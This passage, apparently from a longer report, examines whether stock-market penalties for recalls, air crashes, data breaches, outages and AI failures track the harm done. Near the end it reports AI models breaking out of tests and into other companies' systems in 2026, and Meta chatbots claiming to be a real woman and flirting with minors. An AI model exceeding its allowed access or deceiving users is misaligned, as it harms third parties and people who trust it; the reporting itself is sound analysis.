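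Recalls are also hard for investors to interpret. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) review recall research and note that scholars have variously treated a recall as negative information, a result of short-sighted management and a demonstration of learning. The average market reaction across all recalls combines reactions to companies that ignored a danger for years and companies that found one early.

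### Crashes and fault

Air crashes are more uniform. Nearly all of them are sudden, public and widely reported, and official investigators later establish the cause.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, asked whether the fear of losing passengers is enough to make airlines operate safely. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, but airlines can't insure against losing passengers. The study found little or no loss of demand following crashes before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss following crashes after deregulation. Share values fell by a statistically significant amount, but the fall was quite small relative to the total social cost of the accident.

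*The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) cites Borenstein and Zimmerman's estimate that an airline loses 10% to 15% of one month's passengers after a crash. For an airline with yearly sales of $5 billion, that would be $42 million to $62 million in fares. If a crash kills 100 people and society values preventing each death at $10 million, the deaths alone represent a loss of $1 billion. The airline's lost fares would then equal only 4% to 6% of that loss, even though the victims were its own customers.

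Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit*, found that airlines lost share value after crashes that were their fault but did not lose a significant amount after other crashes.

This comparison is the best evidence that investors can selectively penalize the companies that deserve it. Airlines in both groups had lost an aircraft and faced days of frightening coverage, so if investors had reacted only to publicity, shares in both groups should have fallen. Official investigations usually take a year or more, so investors who reacted within days must have judged the likely cause from early reports, and on average they judged it well.

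The study found a significant loss in one group and an insignificant one in the other, which does not prove that the two losses differ, especially when each group is small. Fault is also separate from the amount of harm, since an airline can be blameless in a crash that kills 200 people and at fault in one that kills three. Because passengers are customers, the study can't show whether investors would penalize an airline for carelessness that killed only people on the ground.

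In January 2025, a passenger jet operating for American Airlines and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Early attention focused on the helicopter and air traffic control, and Salon (2025) reported that the airline's share price had held up, which fits Mitchell and Maloney's pattern. Salon also cited 2013 research that found airline shares can fall further when more people die. Investors may be responding to the harm itself, but deadlier crashes also bring larger claims and more coverage.

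Other research casts doubt on whether investors penalize the right companies. Akyildirim and colleagues found that aircraft engine makers' shares lost an average of 1.64% in the day after a crash involving an aircraft with their engines, and trailed the market by more than 6.5% over the next six months. Profits also fell sharply in the following months, whether or not investigators had identified the engines as a cause.

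Some loss on the first day is reasonable, since nobody yet knows whether the engines failed, but 1.64% is a lot for a large manufacturer. For a company worth $100 billion, it would be $1.64 billion, more than the $700 million to $1.3 billion that Salon reports as insurers' estimated total cost for victims of an air disaster. If uncertainty about the cause explained the whole loss, shares in blameless manufacturers should have recovered once the facts emerged. The six-month figure suggests they did not, though an estimate over such a long window is much less reliable than the one-day estimate.

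In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading by investors. In their view, the resulting costs give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

Investors can reasonably penalize a firm after an accident for which it may not have been at fault. In June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed, killing more than 200 people. Boeing's shares fell about 5% that day, Fortune (2025) reported. If a design defect would have cost Boeing 15% of its value, a 5% fall would imply that investors put the chance of one at about one in three. In a preliminary report a month later, official investigators said that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off, and they recommended no action by Boeing. By then the shares were above their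 pre-crash price. A study that measured only the first day would have recorded a penalty for a defect that investigators had not found.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) compared proactive recalls of American consumer products, broadly those made before people reported injuries, with passive recalls, made afterwards. Companies that recalled products proactively lost more share value than those that waited. Chen and colleagues suggest that investors took an early recall as a sign that the company expected serious losses.

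If managers expect this reaction, they have a reason to stay quiet. Suppose an AI developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model it has already released. Announcing the flaw and withdrawing the model would reduce the company's value by $1.2 billion. If the developer stayed quiet and the flaw later hurt someone and this became public, the company's value would fall by $3 billion. Announcing is cheaper only if the chance of such a failure is above 40%. At a 30% chance, staying quiet would cost $900 million on average, so a developer guided only by its share price would leave the flaw in place.

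The comparison may make waiting look cheaper than it is. Suppose a company that waits loses 2% when newspapers report the first injuries and another 1% when it announces the recall, while a company that acts early loses 2% when it announces the recall. An event study of the recall announcements would record a loss of 1% for waiting and 2% for acting early, even though waiting cost 3% in total. To settle the matter, researchers would have to add up all the losses starting from the first public sign of trouble, as Karpoff and colleagues did for accounting fraud.

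Research on long-term returns supports early action. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) examined 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015. It measured short-term abnormal returns and also used calendar-time portfolios. This method tracks a hypothetical portfolio of every company with a recent recall, updated monthly, to check whether it earns less than its risk would predict. According to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary from the research institute that published the paper, the best strategies for long-term value were recalling voluntarily, working to put things right afterwards and showing commitment to the brand.

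The two results may be compatible. A company starts a voluntary recall without an order from the regulator, but it can still do so after injuries. Investors could also react badly to an early recall, then change their minds when the lawsuits they feared are not filed. But a few large carmakers issue most car recalls, so 280 recalls provide much less independent information than 280 recalls by different companies would.

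### How long the loss lasts: Boeing's 737 MAX

Pruitt and Peterson (1986), in *Security price reactions around product recall announcements*, found that share prices kept reacting significantly to recalls for about two months after the *Wall Street Journal* first reported them.

The defect in Boeing's 737 MAX was partly in its software. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. *Guilt through association* (Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin, 2021) explains that MCAS relied on a single sensor, although advisers had recommended several. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct any malfunction and did not class the program as critical to safety, so the regulator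 examined it less closely.

The table compares Boeing's closing share price, excluding dividends, with the S&P 500 index. The last column shows how far Boeing's shares moved relative to the index.

| Period | Boeing | S&P 500 | Boeing relative to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trading day after the Lion Air crash | −7% | −1% | −6% |
| Lion Air crash to 1 March 2019 | +23% | +5% | +16% |
| First two trading days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash | −11% | +2% | −13% |
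| Ethiopian Airlines crash to the end of 2019 | −23% | +18% | −35% |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash to the end of 2024 | −58% | +114% | −80% |

Four months after the first crash, Boeing's shares had more than made up the initial loss. Boeing had meanwhile reported record sales, which could have hidden a remaining penalty, and early suspicion fell partly on Lion Air's maintenance and pilots. Still, a manager watching the share price would have felt no pressure to ground the aircraft before the second crash, when doing so would have prevented it.

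Boeing's shares fell much further after the second crash, though less than the first headlines suggested. TIME's *Boeing Stock Drops Most Since 9/11 After Second 737 Crash* (2019) reported a fall of 11% during trading on 11 March. By mid-afternoon the fall had narrowed to 6%, according to AviTrader's *Boeing shares tumble as Ethiopia, China and Indonesia ground 737 MAX jets*. The shares fell again the next day as the European Union and India suspended flights, and Jasper and Johnsson (2019) called the combined loss Boeing's biggest two-day drop in almost a decade. When the American regulator grounded the aircraft on 13 March, the price barely moved, presumably because investors already expected it.

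Boeing was worth about $239 billion before the second crash, so a 13% loss relative to the index was about $31 billion. Unlike the loss after the Lion Air crash, this one grew, and by the end of 2019 the company was worth nearly $100 billion less than if its shares had kept pace with the index. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at almost $19 billion.

The other $80 billion is not a reliable measure of lost reputation. Boeing's gap was 35%, but with daily noise of 1.5%, a gap over that many trading days would have to reach about 42% to be statistically significant. Investors may also have expected the costs to keep rising. Still, some of the loss clearly came from customers. Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model* reports that Garuda Indonesia cancelled an order for 49 of the jets, worth around $5 billion, because passengers were asking about the plane.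 The Boston television station WHDH listed other costs to Boeing, including lawsuits by victims' families, compensation claims from airlines and late deliveries.

Investors seem to have reacted more to the grounding than to the deaths. The first crash killed more people, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying and the penalty disappeared. After the second, regulators stopped Boeing from delivering its best-selling product for 20 months. But two crashes were also much stronger evidence of a defect than one, so we can't tell how much investors were reacting to what they had learned about the aircraft and how much to what they expected regulators to do.

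The figures for the end of 2024 are even harder to interpret. By then the pandemic had cut air travel, Boeing had lost money on defence contracts and a strike had stopped its factories. The 80% gap shows that shareholders had not recovered their loss relative to the market, but nobody can say how much of the gap the MAX caused.

Some of the damage spread to Boeing's customers. Cioroianu and colleagues examined airlines' share returns in the 20 days after each crash. Among eight airlines with all-Boeing fleets, five had negative returns after the second crash that were significant at the 10% level or better, compared with three after the first. The estimated size of the losses is less credible. The estimate for Southwest Airlines is a loss of about 2% a day, which would have cut its value by a third over 20 days, but its shares fell far less than that.

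*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) tested whether investors still penalized Boeing five years later, using eight non-fatal incidents from the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell significantly around these dates, while those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. Airline shares as a group did not fall significantly, but those of airlines with many Boeing aircraft, low fares or poor safety records did.

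Investors therefore mostly blamed the manufacturer rather than the companies using its product, and the rivals' gains suggest that investors expected some buyers to switch. Because nobody died, victims' claims can't explain much of the loss, but regulation can explain some of it. Cró and colleagues describe an audit of 737 MAX production that found failures in 33 of 89 tests, and the American regulator gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality control.

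## What data breaches and software outages show

Most AI failures resemble data breaches and software outages more than air crashes, because a fault in a computer system does a little harm to many people. The harm is also divided similarly between the company and its customers. When hackers copy a retailer's customer records, the retailer may lose some trust, but its customers face the fraud that follows, often without knowing which company leaked their details.

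### How the estimates shrank

According to Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Campbell and colleagues (2003) were the first to study cyberattacks with this method. Campbell's team found a highly significant fall in share prices when intruders reached confidential data, and no significant fall otherwise. In the same year, Hovav and D'Arcy found no significant loss after denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. A website recovers from such an attack within hours or days, but a company can't take back stolen data. By analogy, investors should care more about a chatbot that leaks its users' conversations than about one that goes down for an afternoon.

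Later estimates were smaller. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) found that breaches still lowered share prices, but less after September 2001 than before. Richardson, Smith and Watson, in *Much Ado about Nothing* (2019), put the average loss around a breach's disclosure at less than 0.3%, apart from a few catastrophic cases. Their sample of 827 disclosures at 417 companies was large enough to detect an average three-day loss of about 0.2% among very steady shares, or 0.6% among shares of ordinary volatility.

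A loss of 0.3% gives a company little reason to spend more on security. For a company worth $10 billion, this is $30 million, so a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 6% to 2% would be worth only $1.2 million a year. *Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think*, the researchers' summary, suggests that this helps explain why so few large firms spend heavily on cyber defence. It quotes Jason Spaltro, a head of information security at Sony, as saying "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." Spaltro's reasoning is sound for Sony's shareholders, but it leaves out any harm to the people whose data Sony holds.

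The average measured loss could be too low if investors hear about breaches before companies announce them, or if a study uses the wrong announcement date. *Do security breaches matter?* reports negative abnormal returns before the announcements and gives leaked information as the most likely reason.

### When thieves take financial data

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, began with 307 attacks on American companies between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders used hacking or malware to obtain personal information. They checked every date by hand against newswires and could measure returns for 165 of the attacks. They separated attacks that exposed financial information, such as bank details, card numbers or social security numbers, from those that exposed only other data, such as emails or medical records.

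| Event window | All 165 attacks | Financial data taken (118) | Only other data taken (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | −0.84% | −1.09% | −0.23% |
| 5 days | −1.10% | −1.46% | −0.20% |
| 11 days | −1.10% | −1.59% | +0.12% |

The losses in the middle column are statistically significant, while those in the last column are not. But the difference between the two columns is significant only over five days, and only at the 10% level. With 47 attacks in the smaller group, the study could easily have missed a real loss. A regression that controlled for company characteristics gave firmer evidence of a difference, linking the theft of financial data to an additional loss of 1.8 percentage points.

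Investors have good reason to treat leaks of card data differently from leaks of medical records, even if they care nothing about the victims. When a retailer leaks card data, customers notice strange charges, and banks can demand that the retailer cover the cost of fraud and new cards. A patient whose medical records leak may suffer more, but often has no expense to claim back.

Kamiya and colleagues also compared the market penalty with direct costs. Shareholders lost a total of $104 billion in the 75 attacks that were followed by a fall in the share price, and the researchers attributed 99% of this loss to something other than direct costs. That share is too high, because they found direct costs for only 21 of the 75 attacks and in effect counted the other 54 as zero. Among those 21, the listed costs came to about 5% of the loss.

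Choosing only attacks followed by a fall in the share price also guarantees an average loss. If breaches had no effect and random three-day returns had a standard deviation of 2.6%, the shares that fell would still show an average loss of about 2.1%. An earlier version of the research, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), also includes attacks followed by a rise, and puts the average loss after a theft of financial data at $607 million. Direct costs in the 21 documented cases averaged about $57 million. If the two samples are comparable, the market penalty was still about ten times the direct cost.

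Target's 2013 data breach shows how hard it is to check such a figure against later profits. Hackers took the details of almost 70 million of the retailer's customers late that year, and when Target disclosed this on 19 December, its shares fell by 2.2%, or $890 million. Target later spent $100 million on better systems and $292 million on lawsuits and other costs. Its operating profit over the next four quarters was $1.59 billion lower than in the four before. Target was also losing money on an expansion into Canada that it later abandoned, so we can't conclude that investors underestimated the damage on the first day, as they would have if the breach had caused all of the decline.

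Rivals' shares fell too, by an average of 0.37% over three days and 0.92% over eleven. Investors apparently took an attack as a sign that the whole industry was vulnerable. As with AI incidents at banks, rivals can together lose more than the breached company, which doesn't bear their losses. Haislip, Kolev and colleagues (2019) looked for costs to auditors and insurers as well as rivals, hoping to explain why regulators take breaches seriously while investors largely ignore them.

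### What boards did afterwards

Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that lost financial data in a cyberattack with similar companies that hackers had not breached, over the three years after the attack. Sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, mainly at retailers and large companies, although this was significant only at the 10% level. Credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch.

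After the attacks, boards paid more attention to risk. They became 19 percentage points more likely to explicitly monitor risks across the company, and 14 points more likely to have a committee with "risk" in its name. Companies that already had a risk committee were less likely to be attacked, which suggests the change was useful, though companies that set up such committees may also be more careful in other ways.

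Boards also changed how they paid their chief executives. As a share of total pay, bonuses fell by 5 percentage points and stock options by 6.6 points, while restricted shares, which executives can't sell until a set date, rose by 10.4 points. Options reward gambles because they gain value when the share price rises and at worst become worthless when it falls, while executives with restricted shares bear losses like other shareholders. Total pay did not change significantly, so boards seem to have discouraged risk-taking more than they punished the chief executive.

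These results are the best evidence in the breach literature that a failure changes how companies are run. They don't show that the share price caused the change, because a board that had just dealt with hackers, angry customers and state prosecutors had many other reasons to act.

### Two studies of the same years

Two recent studies of cyberattacks on American listed companies from 2012 to 2022 reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. Maréchal and colleagues found no statistically significant average loss. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) found an average loss of $309 million per company on the day of the news.

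Yet the study that found no significant loss has the larger percentage estimate.

| | Maréchal and colleagues | Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 167 | 776 |
| Average three-day CAR | −0.74% | −0.30% |
| Conventional t-value | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| t-value corrected for erratic and correlated returns | −0.7 | not reported |

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts as an event. Maréchal and colleagues started with 106,248 headlines and kept only the first report of each incident. For most companies, they also required at least two months between incidents. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali took their reports from RepRisk, a firm that uses software and analysts to track news of corporate misconduct from more than 150,000 sources. Three-quarters of their events involved companies with an earlier attack on record. Investors may have expected many of these attacks, which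 would make the average reaction smaller. But the RepRisk sample is also more than four times as large, which makes the estimate more precise, so a smaller loss can be statistically significant.

Whether the average share-price reaction is statistically significant depends on the test. In a subset of 126 incidents, Maréchal and colleagues obtained a t-value of −2.6 without corrections and −2.1 after correcting for shares that move together. When they also allowed for returns becoming more volatile around an attack, the t-value shrank to −1.2, which is not significant. The average lost its significance mainly because share prices reacted so differently from one company to another. Nobody has applied the same corrections to the 776 events, but they could easily make that average insignificant too.

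The $309 million figure is also misleading because Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali multiplied the average loss on the day, 0.15%, by the companies' average value, $206 billion. This works only if large and small companies lose the same percentage on average. If a sample contained one company worth $10 billion that lost 0.3% and another worth $402 billion that lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.15% and the average value $206 billion. The method would give $309 million, but the true average loss would be $15 million.

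The study's own results suggest this problem is real. When widely read outlets reported an attack, small companies lost 0.79% over three days and large ones only 0.06%. Kamiya and colleagues' figure of $607 million comes from the same kind of multiplication, so the true ratio of penalty to direct cost may be well below ten.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also report that losses depended on the news source and the severity of the attack. Over three days, companies lost 0.41% when influential outlets carried the news and 0.05% when only minor ones did. Judging by the paper's figures, this gap could easily be due to chance, and the two groups lost almost exactly the same amount on the day of the news. Maréchal and colleagues found no effect of the news source, but they compared Reuters, Twitter and other outlets, which is a poor measure of how many people read the story.

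The evidence on severity is weaker still. RepRisk rated only 18 of the 776 attacks as more than minor. Those companies lost 0.50% on the day, compared with 0.14% for the rest, but over three days they lost slightly less than the others.

Companies lost 0.79% of their market value over three days in first attacks and 0.14% in later ones, which suggests that investors get used to a company's poor security. But Kamiya and colleagues found that companies lost 2.5 percentage points more when a second attack came within a year. A company breached twice in a few months has probably failed to fix the first problem, whereas investors may learn little from another attack several years later.

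Companies with strong privacy policies lost about 1.5 points more than others. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali attribute the difference to a betrayal of trust, which fits Klein and Leffler's theory that a trusted seller has more to lose. An AI developer that advertises its safety might likewise lose more market value after a failure than a rival that promises nothing. If so, investors would penalize broken promises more reliably than harm, and developers could easily limit their losses by promising less.

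When Maréchal and colleagues divided their incidents into eleven types, only data breaches had a significant effect, an additional loss of about 1.3%. In their full sample, this result was significant at the 10% level, where about one type in eleven would be expected to look significant by chance. The result is more credible because Campbell and colleagues had found the same thing in much older data. Healthcare companies appeared to lose even more, but the sample included only a few of them and the estimates varied a lot between methods.

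### Incidents that companies had to report

News reports cover many attacks that don't affect a company's profits. But since late 2023, American listed companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident to the securities regulator within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. Ostertág and Stanek's *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* (2025) examined 48 of these filings. On average, share prices were 3.1% lower after five days, 4.4% lower after ten and 2.7% lower after twenty.

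These losses are several times those in the news-based studies, as one would expect if companies report only serious incidents. But a few collapsing companies account for much of the average. The average fall after the four filings by industrial companies was 21% within five days and 29% within twenty. For the other filings, it was 1.4% after five days and 0.3% after twenty. One company in the sample, Meta Materials, lost nearly 62% on the eighth day for reasons not directly linked to its cyber incident, and soon filed for bankruptcy.

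Ostertág and Stanek also measured every change from the closing price on the day of the filing. If a company filed in the morning and its shares fell that afternoon, their figures leave out that fall. The figures therefore mostly describe what happened after the first reaction. They counted amended filings separately too, so some incidents appear more than once.

A language model then rated the severity of each incident from the text of the filing. It rated three as high, and those companies' shares rose by an average of 2.4% over five days. Three cases are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the attempt shows how little investors can learn from a filing when the company discloses only what it must.

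### The makers of flawed software

A company that hackers breach is usually a user of somebody else's software. An AI developer more often resembles the company that wrote it. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, studied those companies directly. They collected 146 announcements, over about five years, of security flaws in the products of 18 listed software makers. They describe the maker's loss as

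cost to the maker = cost of fixing the flaw + λ × cost to users.

Lambda (λ) is the share of users' losses that returns to the maker through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. If a flaw costs users $1 billion, the fix costs $5 million and λ is 0.1, the maker loses $105 million. In the earlier example, the $40 million precaution paid for itself only if λ was above 0.2.

Telang and Wattal found that software makers lost an average of 0.63% of their value, or about $860 million, on the day a flaw was announced. Licences generally limited the makers' liability, and the researchers had thought investors might ignore flaws altogether, since every large program has some. The direct cost of repair can't explain the loss, because fixing a flaw after release cost tens of thousands of dollars by the estimates they cite. Investors must have expected customers to respond, or have taken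 the flaw as a sign of more to come.

Makers lost about 0.8 points more if they had no fix ready when the flaw became public, and 0.75 points more if the flaw could expose confidential data. They also lost more from severe flaws than from mild ones. These results are among the clearest signs in the literature that investors distinguish between failures by how dangerous they are, at least when the danger is to paying customers.

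The penalty for having no fix ready could be a particular problem for AI developers, who can often make a harmful answer rarer but not rule it out.

Software makers lost no more market value when an outsider found the flaw than when they found it themselves. If this held for AI, a developer would gain little by leaving others to look for flaws, and would get no special reward for looking itself. The evidence on voluntary disclosure is mixed, however, because Chen and colleagues found evidence that investors punish early recalls of consumer products.

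Competitors also look for flaws in each other's products. Telang and Wattal describe a security company that published a flaw in the firewall of its rival Check Point on the day Check Point usually held its annual investor conference. Such tactics reveal information the maker might have preferred to hide, but they also make it harder to tell how much of a fall in the share price was caused by the flaw itself.

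The 0.63% estimate is old, and its 146 announcements come from only 18 companies, so the events are not independent. The largest companies had the most flaws reported because hackers and journalists focused most on their products. The study is still the closest older parallel to the case of an AI developer whose model proves unsafe for the businesses that use it.

### Equifax and CrowdStrike

Two failures produced losses far above any of these averages. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, collects records of people's debts and sells reports to lenders. On 7 September 2017 it disclosed that hackers had obtained the personal information of about 143 million people. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its clients' computers. On 19 July 2024 its own faulty update, rather than an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and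 grounded thousands of flights.

The table uses closing share prices and excludes dividends.

| | Equifax | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | −14% | −11% |
| Lowest close in the following weeks | −35%, after about a week | −36%, after about two weeks |
| Time to regain the old price | about two years | about four months |
| Time to catch up with the S&P 500 | almost four years | about six months |

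In both cases, less than half of the fall came on the first day, so an event study with a short window would have understated it. Equifax's shares were still down almost a quarter two months after the announcement, according to the 2018 version of Kamiya and colleagues' study. They regained their old price in summer 2019, but by then the index had risen almost a fifth.

A recovery like this can mean that customers forgave the company or that they couldn't leave. Most victims of the Equifax breach had never been its customers. Lenders had sent Equifax their records, and the victims couldn't move those records to another bureau. The lenders who bought Equifax's reports had little reason to stop, because the theft didn't make the reports less accurate, and mortgage lenders commonly want reports from all three bureaus. Equifax's revenue rose slightly in 2018.

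The shareholders' loss must therefore have come largely from expected legal costs, new security spending and the threat of regulation. Equifax's market value was still down roughly $4 billion after two months. Its July 2019 settlement with federal and state authorities, for at least $575 million, was a small fraction of that. The chief executive, Richard Smith, and other executives left, which Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali interpret as a signal to investors that the company was dealing with the problem.

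The CrowdStrike outage mostly hurt the company's own customers or people who depended on them. Customers could leave in principle, but they would have had to wait for their contracts to end and replace software on every computer. CrowdStrike reported that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue in the months after the outage, but it had also offered customers extra products on generous terms. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million.

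CrowdStrike lost about $19 billion of market value within two trading days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Shareholders therefore briefly lost more than those customers did, which is the opposite of the problem with polluters. Investors may have overreacted, or reasonably feared lawsuits and customer departures that never came. A manager looking back from early 2025 would have seen a frightening few months but no lasting loss relative to the market.

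Existing customers may stay with a company after a failure because they have forgiven it or because they are locked into contracts. The behaviour of new customers, who are not locked in, would help to show which. If they keep signing up at the same prices, customers have forgiven the company. If they go elsewhere while existing customers renew, the company is relying on locked-in customers, and its share price should fall later.

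Retailers offer a cleaner test because shoppers can easily switch to a competitor. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that revenue fell at the American retailer Home Depot after it disclosed a data breach. Shoppers may have lost little, however, because banks usually refund fraudulent card payments. The paper concludes that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches may be ineffective, since they rely on customers to punish careless companies.

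In a broader study summarised by Maréchal and colleagues, Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found that after a breach, banks lost deposits, other companies lost sales, and the breached companies' shares trailed comparable ones by 3.5% over the following year. Depositors and shoppers can leave easily, and so can many users of AI chatbots. But a business that has built its software around one developer's model can't switch as easily, much like CrowdStrike's customers.

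## Whether AI penalties follow the harm or the headlines

Averages over hundreds of breaches don't show what happened in each one. Public arguments about AI and share prices usually rest on single cases, especially two embarrassing mistakes by Google's chatbots.

### Four famous failures

The table compares four well-known AI failures at large listed companies. The returns show how far each company's share price moved relative to the S&P 500 from the last close before the news. They are approximate and exclude dividends.

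| Failure and date of the news | Harm | Coverage | Two days | Three months | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 8 February 2023 | A false statement about a telescope in an advertisement | Worldwide within hours | −10% | 0% | Microsoft had just presented an AI search engine |
| Google's Gemini image generator, 22 February 2024 | False historical images that offended many people | Worldwide for more than a week | −1% | +17% | Nvidia's results lifted the index; Google later announced its first dividend |
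| Cruise robotaxi at General Motors, 24 October 2023 | A seriously injured pedestrian | Heavy in the United States | −2% | +4% | Quarterly results and a strike; later a $10 billion share buyback |
| Meta's chatbots and minors, 14 August 2025 | Internal rules that let chatbots flirt with children | Worldwide; senators demanded an inquiry | +1% | −25% | Higher AI spending and a large tax charge in October |

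The biggest initial fall followed the least harmful failure, Bard's, while Meta's shares rose slightly after a report that its rules had let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. These cases show what can happen, but they can't be used to estimate a typical penalty. With daily noise of 1.5%, a two-day return must reach about 4.2% to be statistically significant, and only the Bard fall was that large. Over three months the threshold is about 23%. Meta's 25% fall exceeds it, but that period includes an 11% fall on a single day in October after the company reported its results.

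The ranking is also weak evidence. Four cases would rank in exactly the reverse order of their harm by chance one time in 24, and people remember the Bard error partly because the share price fell.

Media coverage doesn't explain the differences well either, since all four stories were widely covered. The falls in share price fit better with how much of each company's profit seemed to be at risk.

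### Whether Bard's error or Google's search business moved the price

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 as its answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In an advertisement, the chatbot credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

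The error hurt nobody and cost almost nothing to correct, so the fall looks like a reaction to a headline. But investors were also reconsidering that week whether Google could stay dominant in internet search. On 7 February, Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google's own presentation, in Paris on the day of the fall, disappointed many viewers.

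Google earned about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022. At the 5% required return used earlier, a $100 billion loss of value corresponds to a permanent $5 billion fall in yearly profit. If each dollar of lost search revenue reduces profit by 50 cents, losing only about 6% of that revenue would reduce profit by that amount. Investors could reasonably have feared losing that much revenue.

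Alphabet's shares fell another 4.4% on 9 February, although nobody had reported a new mistake of similar importance. That fits both a gradual reassessment of the search business and a slow reaction to the headlines. Part of the first day's fall reversed a 4.6% gain from the day before.

Microsoft's Bing presentation also contained errors, including wrong figures from the clothing company Gap's accounts. Microsoft's shares barely moved the day after an independent researcher published the errors on 13 February. Microsoft had little search revenue to lose, which supports the view that Google's market position mattered more than the error. But the Bing errors also received less coverage, and they surprised investors less because they came after Bard's.

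The error and the fear about search are hard to separate because a wrong answer in an advertisement is evidence that the product wasn't ready. Either way, investors were pricing a commercial weakness, not harm to the public. A company that wants to avoid such a loss has good reason to check its advertisements, but also to catch up with its rivals faster, which could make its products less safe.

### Images, a robotaxi and flirting chatbots

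In February 2024 users found that Gemini generated historically implausible images, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google stopped it from generating images of people on Thursday 22 February. Alphabet's shares rose slightly that day, hardly moved on Friday, and fell 4.4% on Monday, after a weekend of commentary.

Alphabet lost 1% relative to the market over the two days starting on Thursday, and about 3% over the two days starting on Monday. The later fall could be a reaction to the publicity, since the main facts were public by Thursday. Or investors may have needed the weekend to decide whether the mistake revealed a wider problem with how Google managed its AI products. Even the 1% is doubtful, because it is measured against the S&P 500, which rose 2.1% on Thursday, largely because Nvidia had reported strong AI chip sales.

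The Cruise accident did far more harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October, California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise denied withholding it.

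GM lost about 2% of its market value over two days, or roughly $800 million. But GM had reported quarterly results on the morning of the suspension. It withdrew its profit forecast and said a strike had already cost it about $800 million, so the strike alone could explain the fall.

Cruise was also losing more than $700 million a quarter. A safety failure that stops a loss-making project can raise the parent company's short-term profits, even if it destroys a business that might have become valuable. GM's shares rose 9% on 29 November, when it announced the buyback and lower spending on Cruise. The buyback probably explains most of that rise, but investors had no obvious reason to regret the cutback at Cruise.

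On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document about the company's chatbots. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children. Reuters also reported that day that a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment had died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

The harm here was serious, and politicians responded within a day, but investors had little reason to expect Meta's profits to fall much. Meta earns most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, which people use for reasons other than AI. A fine as large as its record $5 billion privacy penalty of 2019 would have been about 0.3% of its market value in August 2025, far too little to detect in two days of trading.

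### Models that broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. Meta's case, disclosed on 5 August, was the third in recent weeks in which an AI model had improperly accessed another company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

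The table has no returns for these intrusions, so it can't show whether investors penalized Meta or Google for them. Such returns would be hard to interpret anyway, because investors already knew by August that capable models could break out of tests, and they may have expected Meta's models to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar cases before Meta, but neither had listed shares at the time.

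Investors might also have blamed Meta's testing partner. In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributes the model's internet access to an error by that partner. Mitchell and Maloney found that airlines lost significant value only after crashes that were their own fault, so investors might penalize a developer less when a contractor made the mistake. But the model exploited a weakness in a real company's service, and a better-behaved model could have stopped when it reached that service.

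For Google, the confounding news was even larger, because in mid-September investors were trying to work out whether the whole industry would slow down.

### The fall in AI shares on 14 September 2026

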